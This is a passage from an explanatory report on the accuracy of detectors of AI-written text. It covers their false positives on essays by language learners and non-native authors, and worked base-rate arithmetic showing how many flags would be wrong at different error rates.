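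A formatting difference made one of their own detectors, a Czech version of RoBERTa, look biased against learners. It flagged 47.6% of the learners' essays and 28.4% of the native pupils', but the pupils' essays contained non-breaking spaces, a special character that the detector apparently associated with human writing. With ordinary spaces instead, it flagged 57.6% of the pupils' essays, more than the learners'.

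The manuscripts that Park and colleagues used in their editing study are a far larger sample of second-language writing. With ready-made settings, the 13 open detectors wrongly flagged these shares of the unedited manuscripts from 2018 to 2022:

| Detector | Manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|
| Log-Rank, Log-Likelihood, Entropy, GLTR | 99.8% to 100% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 93.1% |
| RADAR | 88.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
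| LastDE+ | 19.9% |
| MAGE | 16.7% |
| BiScope, DiVeye, LRR, Binoculars | 0.0% to 0.6% |

These rates are better evidence about cut-offs than about bias. The test included no manuscripts by native speakers, so a detector that flagged 100% of the manuscripts might flag native speakers' work just as often. It also included no machine-generated texts, and a detector that never flags anything would also score 0.0%. The test does show that some products flag non-native writers at some settings and others do not. Schnell likewise warns that Liang and colleagues' findings concern the detectors of 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

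No test has given the current versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin the same large set of learners' essays, along with essays by native speakers of the same age on the same questions. Jabarian and Imas used reviews and novels, and Epoch AI used writing by professional authors, so neither study can substitute for such a test.

### How many flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the people it flags, because most writers are honest. Suppose a school checks 1,000 texts, 100 of them machine-written, with a detector that has 90% recall.

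| | False positive rate of 5% | False positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts flagged (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Human texts flagged (of 900) | 45 | 9 |
| All flags | 135 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 45/135, one in three | 9/99, one in eleven |

In general, if π is the share of machine texts, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of wrong flags is

f(1 − π) / (f(1 − π) + rπ)

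The three suites mostly used about as many human as machine texts. With 500 of each, a detector that catches 90% of machine texts and has a 5% false positive rate would flag 450 machine texts and 25 human ones, so one flag in 19 would be wrong. If machines wrote only 10 of the 1,000 texts, even a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch nine of them and flag about ten human texts, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

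In the same calculation, if all 900 honest writers were learners like those who wrote the 91 TOEFL essays, Plagramme's false positive rate of 23.1% would produce about 208 false accusations alongside 90 correct ones, so seven flags in ten would be wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, which Pangram's results on ordinary prose make plausible, about one flag in a hundred would be wrong.

Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reports false positive rates of under 1% for whole documents and under 4% for sentences, according to Pudasaini and colleagues. At 4%, a human-written essay of 20 sentences would have a 56% chance of at least one flagged sentence if the errors were independent (1 − 0.96²⁰). Errors probably cluster in certain essays, which would lower that figure, but a single highlighted sentence is still very weak evidence that a student used AI.
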